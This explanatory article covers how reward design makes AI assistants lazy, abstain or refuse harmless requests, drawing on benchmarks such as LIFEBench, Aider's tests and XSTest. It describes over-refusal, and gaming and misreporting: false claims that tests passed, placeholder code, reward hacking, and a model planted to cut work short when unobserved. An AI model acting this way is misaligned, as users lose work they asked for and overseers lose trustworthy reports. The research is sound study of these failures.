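# How reward design affects low effort and refusals in AI assistants

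## Background: what under-service is and how rewards shape answers

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which developers have trained further to answer requests. In much of this further training, a person or a program gives each answer a score, called the reward, and the training adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers can't score usefulness directly, so the reward is always based on something easier to measure, such as a rater's preference or a passed test. If doing less earns as high a score as doing the whole job, an assistant may learn to do less.

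Under-service occurs when an assistant refuses a harmless question, gives an answer that is too short, or declares a task finished halfway through. Rewards can also have the opposite effect. Some make assistants pad their answers, and others make them guess when they should admit that they don't know.

Under-service is an answer that does both less than the user asked and less than the same model can do. An assistant that attempts a proof beyond its ability and gets it wrong has failed, but it has not under-served the user. Neither has one that answers a yes-or-no question with "yes", since the user asked for no more.

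### One request, five answers

Suppose a user asks for a script that kills every hung process on a server and logs each one, along with a test that shows it works and a short explanation for a colleague who will maintain it.

A full answer contains the script with its log, the test and its result, and a paragraph of explanation. A terse answer has the same script, log and test, but the explanation is only "kills hung processes and logs them". A partial answer has only a script that kills the processes, and it doesn't mention that the log and test are missing. In a needless refusal, the assistant declines, saying that killing is harmful. In the fifth answer, the assistant writes the script and the test, doesn't run the test, and reports that it passed.

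If the model could have done the whole job, the last three are under-service. The false report is the most troublesome because the user can see a refusal and may well notice a missing log, but has no reason to doubt a test that supposedly passed. The terse answer is a matter of judgement. It is concise if the colleague can maintain the script from that one line; otherwise, part of the request is missing and the answer is incomplete. Somebody has to check the answer against the list of things the user wanted, because a word count can't show whether anything is missing.

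Judging whether a refusal is needless also requires a standard, since developers do want some refusals. Under the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, the assistant should follow instructions except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safe partial answer. A request to end a process on one's own server falls into none of these categories. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because the model mistook it for a harmful one. Abstention means declining because the model doesn't know the answer or the question has none. Saying "I don't know" is under-service only if the model did have the answer.

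The simplest way to tell whether a model will not or cannot give a fuller answer is to press the same model for more. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such a check with multi-part requests. One DeepSeek model stopped at about 130 words by default and wrote 712 under a more detailed prompt, against a target of 1,000. Models in the same experiment also dropped entire sections. The jump from 130 to 712 is good evidence that the model was able to write more than it did by default. The remaining 288-word shortfall is harder to interpret, since the model may still have been stopping early or may just be bad at tracking length. The experiment doesn't explain why the default answer was short.

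### How developers train an assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes the standard sequence. The sequence starts with a pretrained model, in this case GPT-3, which has learned to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. This model continues text and has not yet been trained to help users. Because people write both brush-offs and careful replies, all five answers above have some probability before any rewards are applied.

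Supervised fine-tuning comes next. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers, and then trained the model to imitate those examples on roughly 13,000 prompts.

The third step builds the reward model, a second model that predicts how good people will think an answer is. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and every ranking breaks down into pairs with a winner and a loser. For each pair the training minimises

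loss = −log σ(r_winner − r_loser)

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference between two scores thus stands for the odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. With equal scores the prediction is 50%; a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, because only differences count.

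In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model answers about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training adjusts the model to raise its expected score. OpenAI scored a single reply to each prompt and stopped there, so the score did not reflect how the conversation might have continued. A later section discusses this reply-by-reply scoring.

The scores reflect the raters' judgement, which had limits that the paper reports. The raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They had not written the prompts, so they had to infer what the prompt writers wanted. OpenAI also had them put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the finished models. The same cautious refusal could easily rank low under the first instruction and high under the second.

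For mathematics and programming, developers can often do without a reward model. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Bin Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) describes a method in which a program checks the final answer against the known solution, and the model earns a reward only if the answer passes. This is an outcome reward, meaning that it depends only on the final result. It takes little compute, and flattery doesn't increase it. But the model earns nothing for anything the check leaves out, such as an explanation, a log or the reasoning that led to the answer.

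### Proxies

A rating and a passed test are both proxies, measurable quantities that developers reward in place of what they want. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats the reward model's score as a proxy too. The score correlates with a chatbot's usefulness at best, and optimising too much against it makes the chatbot worse. Lambert connects this to Goodhart's law, which in its popular form holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

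Among ordinary answers, raters tend to prefer the useful ones, so training for higher scores at first also makes answers more useful. As training continues, the model also produces answers that score higher than their usefulness warrants, and training reinforces them because of those scores. This can happen without any ill will or cleverness on the model's part.

To measure the effect, researchers need the "true" score, which they don't have for real people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, therefore used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained proxy reward models on its judgements, and optimised against the proxies. The paper measured distance from the starting model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge.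 As optimisation increased this distance, the gold score rose, flattened, and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

How far a model can usefully move from its starting point depends on the data used to train the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, much smaller proxies, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted distance from the starting model. Because of the logarithm, collecting ten times as many comparisons increases the useful distance by only a fixed amount. Both experiments use a model in place of people, so they show that the proxy diverges from the target and how the gap changes as optimization continues, but they don't measure the loss to human users.

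The error can go in either direction. *Quantifying Laziness* mentions reward models that scored detail as quality and so trained models to ramble. Bin Tarek and Beheshti describe a small, clear example of the opposite, from medical multiple-choice questions. Models were told to give their reasoning and then an answer, but the reward depended on the answer. The models put the answer straight into the space for the reasoning, and the reward did not detect the skipped work.

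### Learning from a group of answers

Group-relative training, usually GRPO (group relative policy optimization), is a common way to turn rewards into changes in the model. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and each answer gets a reward. To calculate an answer's advantage, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. *NGRPO* (2025) explains that answers with above-average rewards get a positive advantage, which makes them more likely in future, while answers with below-average rewards get a negative advantage. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) notes that comparing answers within the group saves computing power because it replaces a separate model that would estimate how good an average answer is.

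Suppose four answers to the request for a script each get an outcome reward of 1 if the script kills the hung processes and spares the others, and 0 if it doesn't. If two of the scripts succeed, the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5.

| Sampled answer | Reward | Minus the average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Working script, no log or explanation | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
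| Script with a bug | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Needless refusal | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

This reward discourages the refusal. It scores the full and partial answers the same, so training reinforces both equally. A small length penalty, a deduction that grows with the number of tokens, would give the partial answer the higher score.

Training can favour a better answer only if one appears in the sample, so it can't correct a habit that shows up in every sampled answer. If all four answers leave out the log and all four scripts work, the rewards are identical, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. Even a reward that checked for the log would have no effect, since every answer would lose the same amount.

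### The KL penalty

To stop a model from over-optimising the proxy reward, developers often subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the trained model moves away from the model it started from. OpenAI added one to InstructGPT for this purpose. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the two models, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution, which *Lecture 6* of Lambert's course gives in closed form:

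π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, r(x,y) is the reward, and π* is the best possible trained model. The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by the total Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the starting model writes the full answer 50% of the time and the partial one 10%. If both earn the same reward, the full answer stays five times as common after training, however long it runs. Now let the partial answer score 0.2 higher, perhaps because raters liked how short it was. With β = 1, its odds relative to the full answer rise by a factor of exp(0.2), about 1.2, and the full answer is still about four times as common. With β = 0.1, the factor is exp(2), about 7.4, and the partial answer becomes the more common one. The effect of a slight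 preference in the reward therefore depends heavily on β.

Real training need not reach this optimum. The penalty is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, it raised the proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score. Lambert, however, holds that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations of GRPO drop the penalty by setting β to zero.

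### When declining pays

Several of the disputes over refusals and "I don't know" come down to one piece of arithmetic. Let a good answer earn +1, declining 0, and a bad answer −L. If the chance of a good answer is p, then answering earns on average

p − L(1 − p) = (1 + L)p − L

Declining earns 0, so answering pays only if this is above zero, that is, if

p > L/(1 + L)

At L = 0, wrong answers carry no penalty, so the bar is zero and the model should always answer. At L = 1, it should answer only when it is more than 50% confident, and at L = 5, only when it is more than 83% confident. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), which uses this reward to teach models to hesitate, suggests L = 1 for homework help and L = 100 for medical diagnosis, a bar of 99%.

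By the same rule, a developer who wants answers only above confidence t should set the penalty for a wrong answer to L = t/(1 − t), which is 1 for t = 50% and 9 for t = 90%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes this formula for tests of language models, although it prints a penalty of 2 for t = 75%, where the formula gives 3. The paper also proves that declining is never the best choice when a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Credit for declining raises the confidence threshold, as a penalty for errors does. If "I don't know" earns half a point and a wrong answer earns nothing, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 50%.

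Whether declining is under-service therefore depends partly on whether one uses the reward's L or the user's. Under a reward with L = 5, a model that is 70% sure is correct to decline. But a user who would gladly have taken that answer and checked it has still received less than the model could give. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) observes that once training has fixed L, getting a different balance generally means training again or choosing another model.

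The analysis so far assumes a perfectly rational answerer, which training may not produce. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that a model under this reward can drift towards declining everything, including questions that it would get right. The reward and the KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its starting point, both act on the probability P of answering with a strength proportional to P(1 − P). At P = 1%, each is about a twenty-fifth as strong as at 50%, so the penalty does little to restore answering once the model has nearly stopped. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, which looks like an improvement to a developer watching the curve. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that answering everything loses points on average and that what the model learns on one question carries over to others.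 In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the reward led the model within ten training steps to decline questions that it could still solve.

Group-relative training can also distort the rule. Suppose three of four sampled answers decline and the fourth is wrong. The wrong answer's advantage is −1.73 whether L is 5 or 0.1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels L. A lone correct answer would get +1.73. One success therefore counts as much as one error, so the model learns as though L were 1, whatever value the developer chose, and the confidence needed to answer becomes 50%. Che and colleagues derive this for groups with at most one attempt. The effect seems to have been severe in *EchoSpec* (2026), a paper on training search agents. At L = 0.1, a model following the rule would answer whenever its confidence exceeded 9%, but under standard GRPO the model declined 61–79%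 of answerable questions within 50 steps. Removing the division restored control over how often it declined.

### Looking for the cause

Even when a reward could have taught a model to do less, its low effort or refusals may have other causes. Lambert's textbook describes a well-known example from 2023. An early chat model, asked how to kill a Linux process, refused to harm processes "or any other living being", and Claude 2.1 turned down a similar request about Python processes. Critics blamed such refusals on "too much RLHF" (training on human feedback), but Lambert thinks this conclusion is hasty. The replies also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before the conversation, and modern products may have safety filters that intercept a message before the model receives it. The training itself followed guidelines in which the developer had chosen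 a balance between caution and help.

Each kind of under-service could come from a reward, a system prompt, a setting, a lack of ability or the user's own expectations, and different evidence bears on each explanation. If the reward is responsible, training the same model with a different reward should change the behaviour. A system prompt or an effort setting, which in some products controls how much a model reasons, can be responsible only if changing it alone makes a difference. If the model never does better, however hard it is pushed, lack of ability is the more likely explanation. Sometimes the answer covers everything in the request, but the user expected something they hadn't asked for.

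## How under-service is measured

Under-service means doing less than the user asked and less than the same model can do, so the most direct way to measure it is to compare two answers from the same model. A researcher makes a request in ordinary words to get the default answer, repeats it with an instruction to be thorough to get the pressed answer, and checks how much of the job each one completes.

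Suppose a user asks for eight items. The model supplies five by default, or 62.5%, and all eight when pressed. The gap is 37.5 percentage points, and lack of ability can't explain it, since the model can supply all eight. If the model supplied only seven when pressed, the gap would be 25 points. A differently worded instruction might still get the eighth, so the pressed answer shows only the minimum the model can do. If the model supplied twelve when pressed, the extra four wouldn't count, because the user asked for eight.

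Random variation can create an apparent gap between a model's default answers and the answers it gives when pressed. For example, a model might supply all eight items in half of its answers, whatever the instruction. A researcher who compares one default answer with the best of ten pressed answers will nearly always find a complete pressed answer, and half the time the default answer will be incomplete. The model can supply all eight items, but pressing it doesn't make it do so more often. Comparing averages over the same number of runs in each condition would show this.

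### Pressing GPT-4o and DeepSeek

Yiqing Ma and Jung-Hua Liu made this kind of comparison in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, using three prompts. One asked for an explanation of several named topics in quantum mechanics, one for a list of at least eight challenges in aligning AI with human values, and one for a 1,000-word essay. In the pressed condition, they added a system instruction to be as detailed, exhaustive and lengthy as possible.

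They measured completeness by counting words, counting how many of the requested parts appeared, and scoring coverage from 0 to 1 by checking for keywords that a full answer should contain. The published results give word counts for both conditions, but they give coverage and missing parts only for the default answers.

| Model and request | Words, default | Words, pressed | Coverage, default | Shortfall, default |
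|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, quantum mechanics | 313 | 552 | 0.70 | 2 of 5 topics missing |
| GPT-4o, list | 299 | 269 | 0.90 | 3 of 8 items missing |
| GPT-4o, essay | 326 | 988 | 0.40 | stopped at a third of the length |
| DeepSeek, quantum mechanics | 152 | 414 | 0.30 | topics missing |
| DeepSeek, essay | 130 | 712 | 0.20 | stopped at 13% of the length |

The essay is the clearest case of under-service. GPT-4o wrote 326 words of the 1,000-word target by default but 988 when pressed, so it was able to write nearly the full length. On the quantum prompt, both models left out Bell inequalities, even though the prompt had named them.

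On the list prompt, the pressed answer was shorter than the default one (269 words against 299). Ma and Liu take this as a sign of a brevity bias strong enough to override the instruction. But a 30-word difference between two single answers could easily be chance, and the pressed answer may have fitted more items into fewer words. Calculating the gap that the design is meant to reveal requires a count of the items in the pressed answer, which is missing.

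The keyword score also looks too high. GPT-4o scored 0.90 even though it supplied only five of eight items (0.63 of the list). A few general terms about AI alignment can appear in five paragraphs as easily as in eight.

The pressed condition has another flaw. Ma and Liu added the instruction but also raised the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, from 0 to about 0.7. Either change could have lengthened the answers, and testing all four combinations of instruction and temperature would have separated their effects. The experiment used three prompts, a single word count for each condition and a model from 2024, so it shows that large gaps can occur but not how common they are, especially in current models.

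A model can also drop an item because it has trouble keeping track of many instructions. If it follows each instruction 90% of the time, independently, it will follow all ten in a list only 35% of the time. Ma and Liu cite a 2024 test by Harada and colleagues in which GPT-4o followed all ten about 15% of the time. Having the model check its answer against the instructions and repair it roughly doubled the success rate. Such a check makes a good pressed condition because it points the model to the missing parts rather than just prompting it for more text.

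### Requests for a given length

A request for a stated number of words is easy to score automatically. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 10,800 such requests. It combined 360 writing tasks in English and Chinese with ten target lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese), and phrased each target as an exact length, a maximum or a minimum.

For an exact target, the score depends on the relative deviation d, the output length minus the target, divided by the target:

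score = 100 · exp(5d) if the answer is too short

score = 100 · exp(−2d) if it is too long or exact

An answer 10% too short scores 61, and one 10% too long scores 82. Short answers lose more points because a user can fix a long answer by deleting text, but not a short one. By this formula, GPT-4o's default essay in Ma and Liu's experiment would score 3, and the one it wrote when pressed would score 94.

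Of the 26 models, 23 scored below 60 on exact length targets. The best, OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged 75.4. Most models handled short targets, but none scored above 40 once the target reached 4,096 words. Output limits explain few of the failures. When Zhang and colleagues asked for 32,768 words, or as many as the maker's stated output limit allowed, most models stopped far short of that limit.

The score can't show whether a model tried. A 20-word refusal of a request for 8,192 words scores 0.7, while an attempt that breaks off after 1,600 words scores 1.8. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked the outputs for what they call lazy strategies, which include ending the text early, refusing outright and falsely claiming to be unable to write that much. These became much more common when the requested length exceeded 4,096 words, and at 8,192 words they appeared in more than 10% of answers on average.

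Part of the shortfall looks like inability. When the researchers had each model append a word count to its text, the models tended to overstate the length of long answers that were too short. A model that can't track how much it has written will stop in the wrong place even if its training didn't favour brevity. Zhang and colleagues also found refusals in a base model, which has had only the initial training on text. Rewards in later training therefore can't be the only source of refusals, although they may change how often models refuse.

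LIFEBench has no pressed condition, so it doesn't show how much a given model could have written. The closest substitute it has is a pair of models that other developers had trained further to write long texts. On the 8,192-word target, these scored 22 and 32 points higher than the models they came from. Further training can clearly lengthen answers, but it may have added an ability to write long texts as well as removed a habit of writing short ones.

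### Counting missing code

Length is a poor guide to completeness in programming, where a shorter program may be better. In late 2023, programmers complained that models were replacing code with comments such as "add logic here". *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, a post from the makers of the AI code-editing tool Aider, describes a benchmark that detects such omissions with little human judgement.

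The benchmark has 89 tasks from nine popular Python projects. In each, the model must move a long function out of its class to the top level of the file. The function doesn't depend on the class, and its full code is in the prompt, so the task is close to cutting and pasting. A script parses the edited file into a syntax tree, in which every piece of working code becomes a node. The moved function must have about as many nodes as the original, and the class must have shrunk by about that number. Comments add no nodes, so a function whose body has been replaced with a comment fails the test.

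With Aider's older editing format, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo passed 20% of the tasks and left placeholder comments in 12 of them. Aider then had the model write its changes as unified diffs, a standard format that marks lines to remove with a minus sign and lines to add with a plus sign. The pass rate rose to 61% and placeholders appeared in only 4 tasks, so the model could write code that it had been leaving out. Aider's explanation is that the model now wrote as if a program would read its edits, which discouraged informal notes to a human reader.

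The count of placeholder comments, which fell by two thirds, is better evidence for the claim in the post's title than the pass rate, which does not directly measure laziness. When the pass rate was 20%, the model failed about 71 tasks, and placeholders can account for at most 12 of those failures. The others need another explanation, such as edits that Aider could not apply. The new format therefore did much more than reduce placeholders.

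Aider also used the benchmark to test the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI said was intended to be less lazy. Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reports that the new model did worse than its predecessor with unified diffs, though better with the old format. In April, Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) found that the next release was much more prone to lazy coding than the earlier previews.

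These comparisons are also uncertain. Aider's *Refactoring leaderboard* lists the November model at 50.6% with unified diffs, but the original post reported 61% for the same model and format. That gap of about ten points, whether from chance or from changes to the tool, is large compared with many of the differences between models. The January and April versions scored 33.7% and 34.1% in that format, so there is no sign of a decline between them.

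The leaderboard was last updated in April 2025. Its top entry, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, completes 92.1% of the tasks, which leaves little room to separate better models, and it lists no later models. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* describes a newer Aider benchmark with 225 difficult exercises in six programming languages. It is scored with unit tests, small programs that check what the code does. A placeholder would usually make the tests fail, but so would an ordinary bug, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

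### A model trained to stop early

Researchers can test a detection method only if they know which models have the fault. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) created such a case by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to be lazy. Given a list of 8 to 14 simple items, the model completes the first 25–60% and stops. In one example, a user asks for the categories of ten customer-support tickets, and the model stops after the sixth without comment. It stops early only when its system prompt indicates that nobody will review the answer. A control model trained on the same requests always completes the list.

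Their scoring rule is more exact than a keyword search. An AI judge counts the N items that the user requested and the K items that the answer completes, and the score is

laziness = min(100, 250 · (N − K)/N)

A response that delivers five of eight items scores 94, and one that leaves out 40% or more scores the maximum of 100. Length does not affect the score. A concise item counts as complete, but a placeholder or an offer to finish later does not. The judge excludes refusals and technical cut-offs.

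Kane and colleagues first tried ten probes of types that auditors commonly use. Some supplied the start of the model's reply, and others had it write as a character other than an assistant. Across 100 answers per probe from each model, the probes exposed laziness no more often in the lazy model than in its control. Comparing default and pressed answers could also fail, because the lazy model is supposed to finish the list by default unless it has the right system prompt, so the comparison would show no gap.

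Further training did separate the two models. Kane and colleagues trained both on 450 open examples of laziness, with no special system prompt, but let the training alter only a small random share of the adjustable parameters. A model that already has the habit should learn to display it generally sooner than one that doesn't. When the training could alter 5% of these parameters, the lazy model showed more laziness than its control.

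Of the five faults Kane and colleagues tested, laziness was the hardest to bring out. The difference was greatest at 3–10% of parameters for most of the others, but at 10–50% for laziness. When the researchers trained all five faulty models on every set of examples at 5%, even the lazy model struggled to learn laziness. They suspect that the list format is responsible, since the other faults appear in ordinary prose.

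The method needs access to training and a set of examples of the suspected fault, and its rates of false alarms and misses are unknown. The experiment doesn't test whether rewards cause laziness, because the model learned to be lazy by imitating examples. But it shows that a model can pass ordinary tests and still cut work short under conditions the tester didn't think to include. The same technique also detected a fault the researchers had not planted. A larger Qwen model, known to sometimes claim that it has run code when it can't run code, needed far fewer parameters to learn this behaviour than to learn two unrelated kinds of bad behaviour.

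### Complaints and rising standards

Most accusations of laziness begin with users who feel that an assistant has got worse. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines whether users can feel this way when the assistant has not changed. It uses data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

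The analysis covers 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, in which both models were fixed versions, meaning either dated releases that the developer promised not to alter or models with published weights. Each pair of models was compared with itself over time, so that the arrival of better models couldn't affect the result. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base that averaged 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a before-and-after comparison, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

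Voters' preference for the stronger model of a pair held steady in 2024, at about two thirds of the votes that picked a winner. Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a threshold of acceptable quality. A voter rejects both answers if the better one falls below it, so a rising threshold produces more rejections even if the ranking stays the same.

Adjusting for language, subject and seven measures of difficulty barely changed the result, which suggests that the main alternative explanation, that people began asking harder questions, doesn't account for the rise. On easy English prompts, the rise was still 1.30 points a month. It also appeared among models with published weights and among models whose answers stayed the same length, which makes it less likely that the cause was companies changing how they ran supposedly fixed models. Changes to the website didn't account for it either.

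Individual voters grew harsher by 1.90 points a month on the same pairs of models, so the trend was not just a result of enthusiasts voting early and sceptics later. The later people joined, the harsher they were from their first recorded vote. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make voters harsher in the next. Chen and colleagues conclude that standards rose gradually as AI in general improved.

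The evidence is strong for Arena but has limits. The data end in August 2024, and most of the votes date from that year. Half of the votes concern pairs that voters judged over about two months or less, so the long trend comes from many short overlapping series. The data identify voters by network address, which several people can share. They include no text, so the adjustment for harder prompts relies on labels, and nobody can check what the rejected answers lacked. Voters may have raised their standards or become better at spotting faults. Arena's visitors also chose to spend time comparing chatbots.

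The study implies that a growing number of complaints about laziness is weak evidence of a decline. At Arena's rate, dissatisfaction with an unchanged model would grow by about ten points in six months. The complaints may still be right, because products do change under a constant name. Chen and colleagues cite work by Lingjiao Chen, Zaharia and Zou showing that the March and June 2023 versions of the model behind ChatGPT behaved differently. A sudden rise in complaints about one product but not its rivals would be hard to explain by a slow drift shared by nearly all models. Complaints about omissions that can be counted are also more useful than complaints about quality, although users who look harder will find more omissions. Both points matter for the later dispute over Claude Code.

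Rising standards also affect rewards. If a developer trains a model on "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels collected over several years, the labels reflect different thresholds, so the same answer could be rewarded under the older labels but not the newer ones. Comparisons between two answers are less affected by this problem.

### Designing a sounder test

A sounder test would use a fixed set of prompts, which Arena lacked, and run each one many times, which Ma and Liu apparently did not. If a model gives a complete answer 60% of the time, the standard error of an estimate from 10 runs is about 15 percentage points, and from 100 runs about 5. But repetition can't make up for a narrow choice of prompts. A thousand runs of one essay request give a precise figure for that essay but very little information about code. To follow a product over time, researchers would also need to rerun an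 unchanged model alongside it, so that they don't mistake a shift in the judge's scoring or a revision of the test for a change in the product.

The pressed condition should differ from the default only in the instruction, and it should be tested in several wordings because pressure can backfire. Aider found that GPT-4 Turbo scored lower when told that the user was blind, had no hands and would tip $2,000. A later section covers an experiment on exhortation and incentives. A plain follow-up that names the missing parts is probably a better test of ability than pressure. The trained Qwen model is a reason to vary the system prompt too.

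Scoring should depend on which parts of the task an answer completes, but length can easily affect the score. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) used an AI judge's rating of "effort and engagement" as one measure of effort and the number of tokens as another, on the grounds that longer answers require more computation. But padding also requires computation. If the judge also favors longer answers, the two measures will agree with each other, and neither will show whether the work is complete.

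Finally, the results should list disclosed omissions, silent omissions and refusals separately. The over-refusal benchmarks in the next section provide a more developed method for measuring refusals. Kane and colleagues' rule gives the same score to an answer that stops at the sixth of ten tickets and says that it left out the other four as to one that stops there without saying so. That is correct as a count of completed work, but the disclosure lets the user know to ask for the rest. Without it, the user may put six tickets into a weekly report and believe that it covers all ten.

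## Safety rewards and the refusal of harmless requests

Developers train assistants to refuse dangerous requests, and this training often teaches them to refuse some harmless ones too. This happens partly because a safety reward checks the answer for dangerous content. A refusal contains none, so it scores high whether or not the request was dangerous.

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, ran into an extreme form of this problem while training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. In early runs, they used only harmful prompts and scored the answers with OpenAI's Moderation API, which rates text for hate, violence and other harms. When asked how to make a Molotov cocktail, a model could earn full marks by apologising, leaving the reply blank or remarking that cocktails are sweet. The reward soon stopped rising, the responses became much shorter,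 and the model began refusing harmless prompts.

Most developers also reward helpfulness, so the model has to learn from examples to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. It can pick up on surface features instead of the user's meaning. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) quotes a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Meta's Llama-3-8B declined to respond because a reply might seem discriminatory. A grader that checks only for offensive content would find nothing wrong with that refusal.

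The pay-off rule from the background section shows how uncertainty about whether a request is harmful leads to refusals. Suppose a helpful answer earns 1, a harmful answer −5 and any refusal 0.3. If q is the chance that answering would be harmful, answering earns 1 − 6q on average, so the model should refuse once q exceeds 0.7/6, or about 12%. If it correctly estimates a 15% chance of harm for each of a hundred similar prompts, it will refuse them all, although about 85 are harmless. Without the reward for refusing, the threshold would be about 17% and the model would answer them all.

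### The first benchmarks and their successors

Human raters can reward evasive replies. Anthropic's 2022 work on training a helpful and harmless assistant produced models that evaded sensitive questions, partly because raters favoured evasive replies to hostile prompts. In 2023, the loudest complaints about refusals of harmless requests were about Llama 2's chat models, and researchers began to build tests for the problem.

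XSTest (2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about killing a Python process. It also includes unsafe counterparts. OR-Bench (2024) is much larger because language models produce its prompts. The models write harmful requests, rewrite them to be harmless but still look toxic, and keep the ones that a model is likely to refuse.

Current models refuse few of the safe prompts in older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts built to provoke refusals. Lambert also finds that refusals of innocuous queries have become less prominent, as developers have settled on a narrower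 set of harms. Both findings can be true because users seldom write anything like a FalseReject prompt, so the benchmark shows which harmless requests a model refuses but doesn't measure how often users encounter such refusals.

The same screen compared two ways of counting refusals: a common shortcut, which searches for stock refusal phrases at the start of a reply, and the verdicts of two AI judges. The shortcut put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from the judges, because that model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, which declines in a more conversational way, the shortcut gave a rate of 7.0% and the judges gave 11.5%.

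### Separate rewards and ambiguous prompts

To stop their model from collapsing into refusals, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues developed a training recipe called TARS. It teaches the model to reason before answering and uses a different reward for each kind of prompt:

harmful prompt: reward = 1 if H < 0.1, otherwise 1 − H

harmless prompt: reward = σ(preference score)

H is the answer's highest harm score across the Moderation API's categories. The preference score comes from a general reward model that favours completing the task, and σ is again the logistic function. A refusal can still receive the full reward on a harmful prompt, but on a harmless one it now scores lower than a good answer.

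The recipe also adds prompts from OR-Bench to the harmless set, which reduced refusals without making the model less safe. The evidence for splitting the reward is weaker. When Kim and colleagues scored harmful prompts with the general reward model instead, they got about as good a balance between safety and compliance, though splitting the reward gave them a wider range of balances to choose from.

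In the experiments, the share of harmful prompts in training ranged from 10% to 90%. Models trained on more harmful prompts withstood attacks better, but they also refused more and reasoned less. The pay-off rule may explain this. If most suspicious-looking prompts in training are harmful, the model learns to expect harm from them. Harmful requests presumably make up a much smaller share of ordinary use, so the same expectation makes the model too cautious there.

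### Competing rewards

A model can also reason about a prompt without the reasoning changing its answer. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, gave four open models 1,000 harmful prompts and scored both the reasoning and the final answer. In most cases, the models never explored a harmful line of thought in their reasoning. When they did, their answers tended to become harmful too. Kim and Kumar think reasoning often just confirms a decision the model has already made. They wanted a model that could think through the harmful reading of a prompt, compare it with the harmless one, and still give a safe answer.

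They therefore rewarded harmful reasoning and safe answers together:

harmful prompt: reward = min(H(reasoning), 0.3) + 1 − H(answer)

harmless prompt: reward = average of a helpfulness score and a score for not refusing

The cap of 0.3 limits the incentive for harmful reasoning. In the first version, training applied the total to every token the model wrote, in both the reasoning and the answer.

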